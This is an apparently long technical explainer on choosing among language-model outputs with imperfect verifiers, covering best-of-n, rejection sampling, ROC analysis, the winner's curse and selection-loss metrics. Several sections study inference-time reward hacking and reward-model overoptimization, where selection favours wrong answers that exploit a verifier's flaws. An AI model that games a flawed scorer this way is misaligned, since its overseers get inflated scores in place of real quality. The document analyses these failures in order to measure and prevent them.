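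Another way to raise the ceiling is to call the verifier several times on each candidate. A majority of three calls cuts a random FPR of 0.1 to 0.028 and raises the TPR to 0.97, which lifts the ceiling at p = 0.3 from 0.79 to 0.94. If the phrase alone decides which wrong answers pass, every call accepts the same ones, so the FPR stays at 0.1 and the higher TPR lifts the ceiling only to 0.81.

The equality also fails when the model's outputs change. A new model version, a new prompt or further training might raise the share of wrong answers containing the phrase from 10% to 40%. The die would still accept 10% of wrong answers, but the verifier that favours the phrase would accept 40%, and its ceiling would drop to 0.49. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded wrong sums close to the true value during training, the verifier's false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps.

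### The ROC curve

For a verifier that gives graded scores, TPR and FPR depend on the threshold for acceptance. A strict threshold rejects most wrong answers but also many correct ones, and a more lenient threshold accepts more of both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis across all thresholds. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the verifier accepts nothing, to the top right, where it accepts everything. A score unrelated to correctness gives a straight diagonal line between these corners. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one.

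In the pens problem, lowering the threshold from 1 first admits B, which is wrong, then A and C, which are correct, then D and E, which are wrong. The curve therefore goes a third of the way to the right, straight up to the top, and right again to the corner. The area under it is 2/3, because the correct candidate scores higher in four of the six pairs of one correct and one wrong candidate.

Dorner and colleagues use this curve to compare two ways of selecting. Their best-of-n follows the top-score rule. They use "rejection sampling" more narrowly than the term is often used, to mean drawing one candidate at a time until a score reaches the threshold, then returning that candidate. Because the number of draws is unlimited, the accuracy of this method equals the precision at that threshold, a/s, and it needs 1/s candidates on average.

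Rejection sampling is more accurate than the top-score rule for about the same average number of candidates. If p is again 0.3 and the verifier has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, rejection sampling draws 2.9 candidates on average and is correct 79% of the time. If the same verifier gives accepted candidates a score of 1 and others 0, the top-score rule with three candidates, choosing at random among ties, is correct only 58% of the time. It draws all three candidates even if the verifier would accept the first, and it must return one of them even if the verifier rejects them all.

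Dorner and colleagues prove that rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n when both use the same average amount of compute and the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right. This condition holds when answers with higher scores are always at least as likely to be correct. The curve for the pens problem violates it at the start, because the highest-scoring answer is wrong.

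In practice, rejection sampling is hard to run in parallel because it draws candidates one after another, and the threshold controls the number of candidates only indirectly. With a single threshold, hard questions also take more candidates. In the example, a question with p = 0.02 takes 8.6 candidates on average, and its accuracy is still only 16%.

The accuracy of best-of-n depends on the whole curve. The system ships a wrong answer if a wrong candidate outscores the n − 1 others. For a given wrong candidate, let F be the share of wrong answers that score higher, and let T(F) be the share of correct answers that do. Another random candidate scores below it with probability

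ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

All the others do so with probability ψ(F)^(n−1). Any of the n candidates can be the winner, each is wrong with probability 1 − p, and F is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. This gives

best-of-n accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF,

with the integral from 0 to 1. For n = 2 it reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p) times the area under the curve. With two candidates, then, only the area matters. As n grows, ψ(F)^(n−1) becomes tiny except near F = 0, so the result depends more and more on the bottom left corner of the curve, where the highest scores are.

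In the limit, only the slope at that corner counts. Call it r. It is the ratio of TPR to FPR under an extremely strict threshold. If the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, both methods converge to

r · p / (r · p + 1 − p),

which is the precision ceiling with r in place of TPR/FPR. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, both converge to 1. And if a wrong answer like B in the pens problem can always turn up with the top score, then r = 0, and best-of-n eventually gets the question wrong every time.

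### Why small n does not predict large n

At small n, accuracy depends mostly on parts of the ROC curve that don't affect the limit as n grows. Dorner and colleagues use this to prove that the limit can't be predicted from accuracy measured up to any chosen n. For any verifier whose best-of-n accuracy has a limit below 1, there are two others with almost the same accuracy up to that n, one whose accuracy later falls to 0 and one whose accuracy rises to 1.

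Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is a wrong answer that the verifier scores above all others. With eight candidates, this changes the outcome less than 1% of the time. With 5,000 candidates, the pool contains such an answer 99% of the time and the verifier selects it, so accuracy is near 0. If the rare top-scoring answer is correct instead, accuracy approaches 1. Accuracy at n = 8 is nearly the same in both cases, so nobody could use it to tell them apart.

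If the ROC curve is concave, accuracy cannot fall as n grows, which rules out the collapse. The accuracy measured at one n is then a lower bound on accuracy at any larger n, but there is still no useful upper bound. So if best-of-n accuracy does decline with n, as it did in the early GSM8K work of Cobbe and colleagues, the curve must not be concave on some questions.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and as judges that scored each answer from 0 to 10. For a few individual questions, they drew 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curves and found that predicted accuracy closely matched simulated accuracy. They used the same answers for the curves and the simulation, so the agreement confirms the formulas but is little evidence of how well a curve from one sample predicts accuracy in another. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical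 across judges up to n = 3 and then diverged.

The theorems apply to single questions, but the pattern also appeared over all of GSM8K and MATH-500. Rejection sampling did better when the average number of candidates was low, and best-of-n caught up as it increased. On GSM8K, a 4-billion-parameter judge and a 32-billion-parameter judge gave the same accuracy with few candidates, and a noticeable gap emerged with more. Someone who compared the judges using only a few candidates would have seen no reason to choose the larger one.

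Accuracy can still be forecast when the verifier gives accept/reject verdicts, because p, TPR and FPR are properties of single candidates. A modest labelled sample can estimate them, and the formula then gives the accuracy for any n. Iyengar tried this with 32 candidates per question and a simulated verifier. Over values of n up to 8,192, the predictions were off by 1.9 points on average, compared with 7.6 points for a power law fitted to the early accuracy curve. With real tests on CodeContests, the errors were 2.1 points for the formula and 2.8 for the power law. For the top-score rule on software issues, the power law did better, with an error of 1.6 points against 3.3. Forecasts for that rule depend on how the highest scores are distributed, and a small sample contains few of those scores.

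### The winner's curse

Random error also produces the winner's curse, in which the top score is on average too high. A second, independent score for the same candidate would usually be lower, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Decision analysts call the winner's curse the optimizer's curse, and they call the average overstatement expected disappointment.

To see how large it is, suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Let V be the variance of the noise and λ the reliability, which is the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality. Arbuzov gives the average overstatement of the winner as

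√(V(1 − λ)) · m(n),

where m(n) is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100, so it keeps growing, but slowly. V covers the whole error in the score. A lasting quirk of the verifier, which scoring the same candidate again would not average out, counts too.

Suppose the candidates' true quality has a standard deviation of 6 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 8. The scores then have a standard deviation of 10, and λ is 36/100 = 0.36. The table shows the average result, in points above the mean candidate.

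| | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's score | 10.3 | 17.7 |
| Winner's true quality | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Overstatement | 6.6 | 11.3 |
| True quality of the best candidate | 6.2 | 10.6 |

Increasing the number of candidates from four to 16 almost doubles the amount by which the score overstates the selected answer's quality, but the answer's true quality still improves by 2.7 points. This overstatement is separate from the quality lost by failing to select the best candidate. At n = 16, the score is 11.3 points too high, while the selected answer is 4.2 points worse than the best candidate.

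If all 16 candidates are equally good, λ is zero and the overstatement reaches its maximum of 14.1 points, but the selection loses no quality because there was no better candidate to miss. In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the expected disappointment and confirmed that it shrinks as the true values of the alternatives lie further apart.

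Correcting the inflation often doesn't change which candidate is chosen. The standard correction shrinks each score towards the mean, keeping only a fraction λ of its distance from the mean. In the example, this reduces the winner's 17.7 points to 6.4, which is right on average. The same candidate still wins because every score shrinks by the same factor. The choice can change only if some scores are noisier than others and so need more shrinking.

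*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* tested the same arithmetic on language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each round, the system scored four rewrites on a small set of questions, and the best one's score was compared with its accuracy on separate questions. With 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average rewrite was only 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and several set sizes, the normal model predicted this ratio with an average error of 0.064. The noise came from the small question sets rather than a faulty verifier, but the formula applies to both. In full runs that reused the same questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

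When answers are either right or wrong, a verifier's confidence in the selected answers can be compared with the share of them that are correct. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports two separate measures. Best-of-n accuracy is the share of selected answers that are correct. Best-of-n calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the selected answers only.

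That restriction to selected answers matters even for a verifier that looks well calibrated. On the invented benchmark with easy and hard questions, 77% of all accepted candidates are correct, so a verifier that gives each one a confidence of 0.77 is correct on average. But most accepted candidates come from easy questions, and the system returns only one answer per question, so hard questions make up a larger share of the returned answers. With large n, only 59% of the returned answers are correct, 18 percentage points below the stated confidence.

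## How favoured wrong answers win as n grows

With accept/reject verdicts, accuracy levels off at the precision ceiling, which depends on the verifier's average precision over all accepted candidates. The top-score rule has a different limit because only the highest scores matter at large n. Iyengar proves that accuracy under this rule approaches the share of correct answers among candidates at the highest score level that any candidate reaches.

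The new limit may be above or below the average precision. Iyengar found examples of both with Weaver, a method that combines the scores of many weak verifiers into one. On MATH-500, choosing the candidate with the highest Weaver score was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same rule was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge call per candidate.

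### A feature that outranks everything

Suppose that half of a model's candidates for some question are correct. Another 2% are wrong but have a feature that the verifier scores above everything else. The verifier ranks all the others properly, with every correct answer above the remaining 48%, which are wrong. The system then ships a correct answer whenever no candidate has the feature and at least one is correct. The chance that no candidate has the feature is 0.98^n, and this includes the chance, 0.48^n, that all n are ordinary wrong answers. So

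accuracy = 0.98^n − 0.48^n.

The table compares this with a milder flaw, in which the verifier scores the same 2% of candidates only as high as the correct answers. These candidates are 4% of all wrong answers, so with this flaw the verifier has a false-positive rate of 4% and a precision ceiling of 0.50/0.52, or 0.96.

| n | Feature ranked above everything | Feature ranked level with correct answers | Coverage |
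|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Up to two candidates, the flaws are almost indistinguishable. After that, accuracy in the first case peaks at n = 5 and then falls, and from n = 35 on it is worse than with a single candidate. Going from n candidates to n + 1 changes it by

0.52 · 0.48^n − 0.02 · 0.98^n.

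The first term is the gain from finding the first correct answer, and it roughly halves with each added candidate. The second is the loss from drawing a candidate with the feature when the system would otherwise have been right or at least no worse off, and it hardly shrinks.

Making the feature ten times rarer only moves the peak from n = 5 to n = 8, but it delays the collapse about tenfold, so accuracy drops below 50% at n = 347. Making the question harder moves the peak much further. If only 5% of candidates are correct and 2% still have the feature, the best n is 24, with an accuracy of 44%. At n = 64, accuracy on the hard question is 26%, almost the same as on the easy one, because both now depend mainly on whether any candidate has the feature.

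A conventional test of this verifier would raise little suspicion, because the verifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 96% of the time.

### Accuracy by score rank

The same calculation works for any verifier. Rank all the answers a model might give to a question by their scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let Q(u) be the share of correct answers at rank u. The best of n candidates has rank u with density n·u^(n−1), so

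accuracy = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du,

with the integral from 0 to 1. In the toy case, Q is 0 up to rank 0.48, then 1 up to rank 0.98, then 0 again, and the integral gives the formula above. At n = 64 the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time, so a fault confined to that 1% can dominate the result while barely changing any average over all scores.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity to prove that the accuracy curve cannot have more turns than Q. If Q never falls, neither does accuracy. For a single question, this is the result already given for concave ROC curves. If Q rises and then falls, accuracy has at most one peak. The proof also covers the average over a benchmark, as long as the ranks are taken within each question before averaging. Since only ranks enter the formula, recalibrating the scores without changing their order does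 not help.

### The highest correct score against the highest wrong one

Best-of-n succeeds when the best-scoring correct candidate beats the best-scoring wrong one. Yano and colleagues work out how these two top scores grow with n. On a question with solve rate p, a large pool of n candidates contains about np correct ones and n(1 − p) wrong ones. Extreme value theory describes the maximum of many random draws. For most distributions, the rescaled maximum follows one of three standard forms, depending on whether high values become rare quickly, become rare slowly or stop at an upper limit.

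They apply this to both groups and find that, as n grows, accuracy tends to 1 if the highest correct score pulls ahead and to 0 if the highest wrong score does. It tends to a value in between only if neither pulls ahead.

At small n, the change in accuracy depends on how the scores of typical candidates compare. Going from one candidate to two raises accuracy exactly when a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. Combining the behaviour at small n with the limit as n grows gives four phases. The last column of the table gives the conditions for each phase when scores are normally distributed.

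| From n = 1 to n = 2 | Limit | Typical course | Correct answers, compared with wrong ones, have |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | 1 | steady improvement | a higher mean and at least as large a spread |
| falls | 1 | decline, then recovery | a lower mean and a larger spread |
| rises | 0 | improvement, then decline | a higher mean and a smaller spread |
| falls | 0 | steady decline | a lower mean and no larger spread |

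Yano and colleagues call the third phase reward hacking. To see why spread matters so much, let correct answers have mean score μc and standard deviation σc, and wrong answers μw and σw. The highest of n normal draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The means stay where they are while the square root keeps growing, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the highest score, however far behind it started. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turning point

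n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and σc = 1, the turning point is at about n = 7 for σw = 1.5 and about n = 3,000 for σw = 1.25, so a modest change in the spread of wrong answers moves it by a factor of about 400.

Yano and colleagues note that n* is only a first approximation to the n at which the highest wrong score catches up, not the exact n with the best accuracy. They report that the two agreed well in their simulations, but the agreement depends on the parameters. If half of all candidates are correct, an exact calculation shows accuracy peaking at n = 5 for σw = 1.5, which is close to the formula's value. For σw = 1.25, accuracy peaks at about n = 30, a hundredth of n*. It is 74% there and falls to 63% by n = 3,000.

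The gap arises because accuracy starts to fall well before wrong answers win most of the time. In the second example, an answer is most likely to be correct if it scores about 2.8, a score that only 2.5% of candidates exceed. With 30 candidates, the winner tends to score near 2.8. With more candidates, it tends to score higher, where correct answers are still the majority, but a smaller one.

Even when accuracy approaches 1 as n grows, an imperfect verifier slows the approach. Coverage on a single question approaches 1 exponentially in n. With normally distributed scores, accuracy approaches 1 only as a power of n if the scores of correct answers have the larger spread, and more slowly than any power if the spreads are equal.

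### Where accuracy fell in practice

To test the theory, Yano and colleagues used the responses that Brown and colleagues had released, 10,000 for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. The problems came from MATH, GSM8K, CodeContests and MiniF2F, a set of formal proof problems. Six reward models that rank near the top of a public benchmark scored every response, and the researchers simulated selection at each n by drawing 1,000 random pools. The table shows accuracy for the four of these six models with published figures at each n. Three are from the Skywork series and one is from the Allen Institute for AI.

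| Reward model | All problems, n = 32 | All problems, n = 8,192 | Reward-hacking cases, n = 32 | Reward-hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

With all four reward models, average accuracy over all problems kept rising up to the largest n, but only by 3 to 6 points for 256 times as many candidates. It fell only in the cases that Yano and colleagues set apart because reward hacking occurs in them. Those columns therefore show how far accuracy can fall but not how often it does.

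One might have expected worse results from the score distributions. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but wrong answers had a larger spread, the condition under which accuracy rises and then falls as n grows. In summary figures for three combinations of dataset and generator, wrong answers had the larger variance in 16 of 18 comparisons. Both exceptions were on MATH with the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model.

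One explanation is that many turning points occur at values of n too large to reach in practice. For RAMO, another of the six reward models, on GSM8K answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the condition is met and the summary figures put into the formula give an n* of about 22, so the predicted decline could be observed. Yano and colleagues also saw reward hacking particularly often with RAMO. The condition is also met for Skywork's Llama-based reward model on MATH answers by Pythia-12B, but the two spreads are so similar that n* has 45 digits, and nobody could observe the predicted decline.

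The other explanation is that a large spread doesn't always mean more high scores. On GSM8K, the scores of wrong answers were skewed downwards with all six reward models. Much of their variance therefore came from answers with unusually low scores, which never win. A normal distribution also fits many of the scores poorly, so variance is a rough guide to how high the top scores are. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, the scores of wrong answers passed a standard test of normality on only 9% of the Pythia problems.

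Gui and colleagues found even fewer declines. They examined public data with 32 responses per question, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and instruction-following. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top scores rarely went wrong, and only in code generation. However, the data cannot show declines that begin beyond 32 responses.

In a longer test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models were given both the question and the answer, no accuracy curve had a statistically clear fall. The only clear failure came when the Tulu reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the question. Accuracy peaked at n = 4, rather than at n = 64 as it had with the question, and then fell 6 points by n = 256. The top 1% of answers by score were 3 points less accurate than the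 average answer, whereas they had been 5 points more accurate when Tulu was given the question.

The unusual input format is a more likely cause of this decline than missing information alone. When the researchers masked the question but kept the usual format, the reward model had no more information about the problem, yet the decline almost disappeared. In a deployed system, a formatting mistake like this could go unnoticed because accuracy would still improve over the first few candidates.

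### Reward hacking as a definition

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) formally define this pattern in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They consider a selection method with a setting, such as n, where increasing the setting raises the expected score and moves the output further from what the model would write by itself. Inference-time reward hacking occurs if, beyond some value of the setting, the expected true quality is lower than at that value, although the expected score keeps rising. They call the value with the highest expected true quality the hacking threshold, which is n = 5 in the toy case.

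This definition describes the shape of a curve, whatever its cause, so a system can meet it without verifier exploitation, and exploitation can occur in a system that doesn't meet it. With the toy verifier at n = 3, a system is below the hacking threshold and more candidates would still improve its accuracy, but it already returns an answer with the favoured feature 6% of the time. Accuracy can also fall as n grows even if no feature is involved, as the example with normally distributed scores showed.

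Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, which gives the same four courses as Yano and colleagues' phases. They call decline followed by recovery "reward grokking". They state the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 in the toy case is a correct answer that scores above even those with the feature. Accuracy then turns twice, peaking at n = 5, falling to about 3% around n = 250 and rising to 99% by n = 50,000. A single turn is guaranteed only if Q itself turns at most once, which is the condition in Gui and colleagues' version. The first peak in an accuracy curve therefore need not be the highest.

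In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made the score wrong for the highest-scoring responses. A small Pythia model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt, and the score equalled true quality except at the top of the range, where they reversed the relationship. As n grew, true quality rose and then collapsed. In another experiment, they trained small reward models on preferences generated by an established reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality, and flipped a quarter of the preference labels in some runs. Quality again rose and then fell in some cases, although they had not deliberately made the highest scores wrong.

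### The first scaling law

This way of measuring the decline, with one reward model's scores treated as the truth, goes back to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which OpenAI researchers posted in 2022 and published in 2023. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its preferences, then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one.

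The grade first rose and then fell. To describe the curve, they measured how far selection moves the output away from the model's own, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For best-of-n it is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of this quantity, the gain in true reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it in an experiment with n up to 60,000, so it was a genuine prediction. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which means a later and gentler decline.

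In the formula, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, getting from the peak to zero takes many more candidates. If the peak is at n = 64, quality returns to the level of a single candidate only at about n = 900,000. In the toy case, quality fell back to that level at 35 candidates. A smooth law fitted to averages over many prompts therefore does not show how abruptly selection can fail on a single question with a strongly favoured feature. Still, OpenAI reasonably concluded that best-of-n applies only a little optimisation, since it takes about 60,000 candidates to reach a divergence that reinforcement learning routinely reaches.

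The paper attributes the reduction in α to ordinary noise, which makes selection less effective. It attributes the decline, and hence β, mostly to extremal Goodhart, in which selection pushes answers beyond the range where the reward model learned to judge them. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model would keep preferring longer ones past the point where length helps. This explanation is plausible, but the curve alone cannot establish it. Independent, normally distributed noise cannot cause a decline, as explained earlier, but the paper acknowledges that other kinds of noise might.

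### Noise that produces the same fall

Gui and colleagues analysed other kinds of noise, first assuming that the score is the true quality plus independent noise. The outcome at very large n then depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If they become rare very quickly, as under a normal distribution, an extreme score is strong evidence of quality. If large errors are common enough, an extreme score only shows that the verifier made an extreme error, which happens to good and bad answers alike.

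The table gives the limits for a question with a 50% solve rate, where the average score is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

| Noise in the scores | Accuracy at very large n |
|---|---|
| Normal, with the same spread for all answers | 100% |
| Laplace (errors shrink in frequency exponentially), scale 1 | 73% |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t, same for all answers | 50% |
| Normal, with a larger spread for wrong answers | 0% |

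When the noise in a verifier's scores is heavy-tailed, accuracy can rise with n and then fall back to that of a single candidate. Reward hacking, as Khalaf and colleagues define it, can therefore occur even when the verifier favours no particular feature. A stronger correlation between score and quality makes the decline later and smaller but cannot prevent it.

How soon accuracy starts to fall depends on how heavy the tail is. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, Gui and colleagues saw a clear decline under Student's t distributions with up to 6 degrees of freedom, at every correlation they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the distribution is nearly normal, accuracy was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall.

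*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more optimistic result for rewards whose chance of exceeding a value t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. This allows for fairly heavy tails but excludes the heaviest, such as Student's t. The expected reward under best-of-n can then grow no faster than about (ln n)^(1/θ). The paper concludes that best-of-n avoids severe "catastrophic Goodhart", a failure known from reinforcement learning in which the score rises enormously while true quality does not improve. But limiting how high scores can rise does not guarantee that the selected answers are correct. In Gui and colleagues' model, noise with θ below 1 still brings accuracy back to that of a single candidate.

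The last row of the table, where the larger spread again wins, is closest to what Yano and colleagues found in real scores. In Gui and colleagues' simulations, noise that was largest for the worst answers made the selected answer worse than a random one. One of the verifiers that failed this way still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

Independent heavy-tailed noise in the verifier's scores can make accuracy fall back to the single-candidate level as n grows, but not settle below it. If accuracy does settle below that level, wrong answers have some advantage among the highest scores. The verifier might favour a feature that is more common in wrong answers, or it might be less certain about wrong answers and score them more erratically.

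The mean and standard deviation of the scores cannot show whether a verifier favours a feature of some wrong answers or just scores wrong answers noisily. Suppose ordinary wrong answers have a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and 4% of wrong answers have a feature that adds 5 points. The standard deviation for all wrong answers is then 1.4. A verifier that favours no feature but gives noisier scores to wrong answers could have the same standard deviation. If their means also matched, Yano and colleagues' formula would give both verifiers the same turning point, even though removing the feature would fix only the first.

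## Measuring how much accuracy selection loses

A system can return a wrong answer because none of its candidates was correct, or because the verifier chose an incorrect candidate over a correct one. A better verifier can only fix the second kind of error. The selection loss is the share of questions on which that error occurs. Measuring it shows whether selection is failing at all, which is useful to do before asking whether noise or a favoured feature misleads the verifier.

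### Splitting the failures

Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, counted both failures for a knockout tournament where model judges compare two candidates at a time. The table gives their results with 16 candidates per problem. HMMT is a mathematics competition, and the Humanity's Last Exam questions are very hard, multiple-choice, and drawn from many academic fields.

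| Problems | Generator | Shipped answer correct | No correct candidate | Correct candidate passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT | GPT-5.2 | 41.9% | 57.0% | 1.1% |
| HMMT | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.1% | 34.4% | 6.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.2 | 15.3% | 72.0% | 12.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.0% | 34.3% | 13.7% |

A perfect verifier would raise GPT-5.2's accuracy on HMMT by only about one point, so there is little reason to improve the verifier for that benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.2 also failed mostly because it never produced a correct answer. But it did produce one on 28% of the questions, and selection picked a wrong answer on nearly half of those.

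Coverage is harder to interpret on multiple-choice questions because it includes lucky guesses. Eight random guesses at a question with six options include the right answer 77% of the time. Some of the correct candidates that the selector passed over may therefore have been right only by chance.

For code, Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, further divide selection failures into those caused by the tests and those caused by the selection rule. Their models write both candidate programs and tests, and the rule chooses a program based on which tests each one passes. A failure is due to the tests if a correct program and a wrong one pass exactly the same tests, because no rule that uses only the test results can tell them apart. It is due to the rule if the results differ and the system still selects the wrong program.

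To separate these causes, they calculated the accuracy of an ideal rule that makes the best possible use of the test results. With 500 candidates per task, the actual rule was 4 to 8 points less accurate than the ideal one, which was 5 to 19 points below coverage. On the benchmark BigCodeBench, the tests were the main problem. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition programming tasks, 57% of tasks had no correct program among the 500, so neither better tests nor a better rule could have solved them.

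A selection method that improves accuracy overall can also introduce new mistakes. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, compared several ways of choosing among five programs against always using the first, over 2,888 runs of LiveCodeBench tasks. A model judge from the same family as the generator replaced a wrong program with a correct one 199 times and did the reverse 98 times, for a net gain of 3.5 percentage points. Tests that the model wrote itself made 80 corrections and 2 new mistakes, for a gain of 2.7 points. The gains are similar, but anyone replacing a system that already works would probably prefer the tests. The benchmark's public tests were better than both, with 235 corrections and no new mistakes.

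### Recovery

Selection loss depends on how much there was to gain as well as on how well the verifier chooses. Recovery is the share of the possible gain that selection achieves:

recovery = (shipped accuracy − random-choice accuracy) / (coverage − random-choice accuracy).

Random-choice accuracy is what the system would get by shipping any candidate at random. A perfect verifier has a recovery of 100%, a blind choice has 0%, and a verifier that does worse than a blind choice has a negative recovery. (The "gain kept in selection" in the earlier comparison with training is the same quantity.)

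Suppose coverage is 80%, random choice is right 40% of the time and shipped accuracy is 55%. The selection loss is 25 points and recovery is 15/40, or 37.5%. If random choice were right only 10% of the time and the other two figures stayed the same, the loss would still be 25 points, but recovery would be 45/70, or 64%.

Recovery means little when perfect selection would barely improve accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Hu found that all five candidates gave the same answer 88% of the time and that perfect selection would have added only 3 percentage points. That is about six questions per run, so one question changes recovery by about 17 percentage points.

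How recovery changes with n depends on the scores. Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, consider candidates whose score and true quality both follow a normal distribution, with correlation ρ within each pool. A candidate whose score is one standard deviation above average has an expected quality ρ standard deviations above average. The highest of n scores averages m(n) standard deviations above the mean, so the selected candidate's quality averages ρ · m(n) standard deviations above the mean. The best candidate's quality averages m(n) standard deviations above the mean, so recovery, measured in quality instead of accuracy, is ρ for every n above 1.

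The earlier example of the winner's curse fits this. The correlation there was 0.6, and the winner had 60% of the best candidate's advantage with both four and 16 candidates. The loss still grew from 2.5 points with four candidates to 4.2 points with 16, because the best candidate's advantage was larger.

Jiang and colleagues tested the rule on generated videos that a benchmark scores for physical realism. The correlation within pools explained 63% of the variation in recovery. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raised the best video's score by 9 points, but the verifiers they tried didn't reliably select better videos from the larger pools.

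When answers are either right or wrong, recovery can fall steeply as n grows. For example, the verifier from the success formula accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a question with a solve rate of 2%, its recovery is 60% with eight candidates and 16% with 100. Any report of recovery should therefore include n.

### Why overall agreement misleads

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with reference labels across all questions and answers. A judge can raise this correlation by giving higher scores to answers to easy questions, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

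On the invented benchmark with solve rates of 50% and 4%, a judge that can tell only whether a question is easy or hard might score every answer to an easy question 0.5 and every answer to a hard one 0.04. Its scores would correlate with correctness at 0.52, but all candidates for a question would tie, so selection would be random and recovery would be zero.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found a milder version of this in practice. GPT-5 scored four answers from Llama models to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. It scored each answer from 0 to 100, and the study treated the reference scores supplied with the data as the truth. The overall correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average from both. Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5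 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% of the variance in the judge's. Some prompts received worse answers from every model, and both sets of scores were lower on those prompts, which raised the overall correlation. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied.

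Landesberg then compared five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Recovery is close to the within-prompt correlation for all five, much as Jiang and colleagues' rule predicts. But on two other datasets, Landesberg measured within-prompt correlations of 0.63 and 0.62, while the recoveries were 87% and 50%. It is therefore safer to calculate recovery directly than to infer it from the correlation.

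Recalibrating the scores and adding easy comparisons can also improve the overall correlation without improving selection. Recalibration that kept the scores in the same order raised the correlation by about 23% on average over the five judges and left recovery almost unchanged. The easy comparisons came from the Chatbot Arena data, which contained one deliberately bad answer per prompt. Including these answers raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at choosing between the serious answers.

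The gap is smaller when questions differ less. On a set of mathematics problems with right-or-wrong labels, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variance in the labels. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-problem correlation was 0.30, but recovery was still only 30%.

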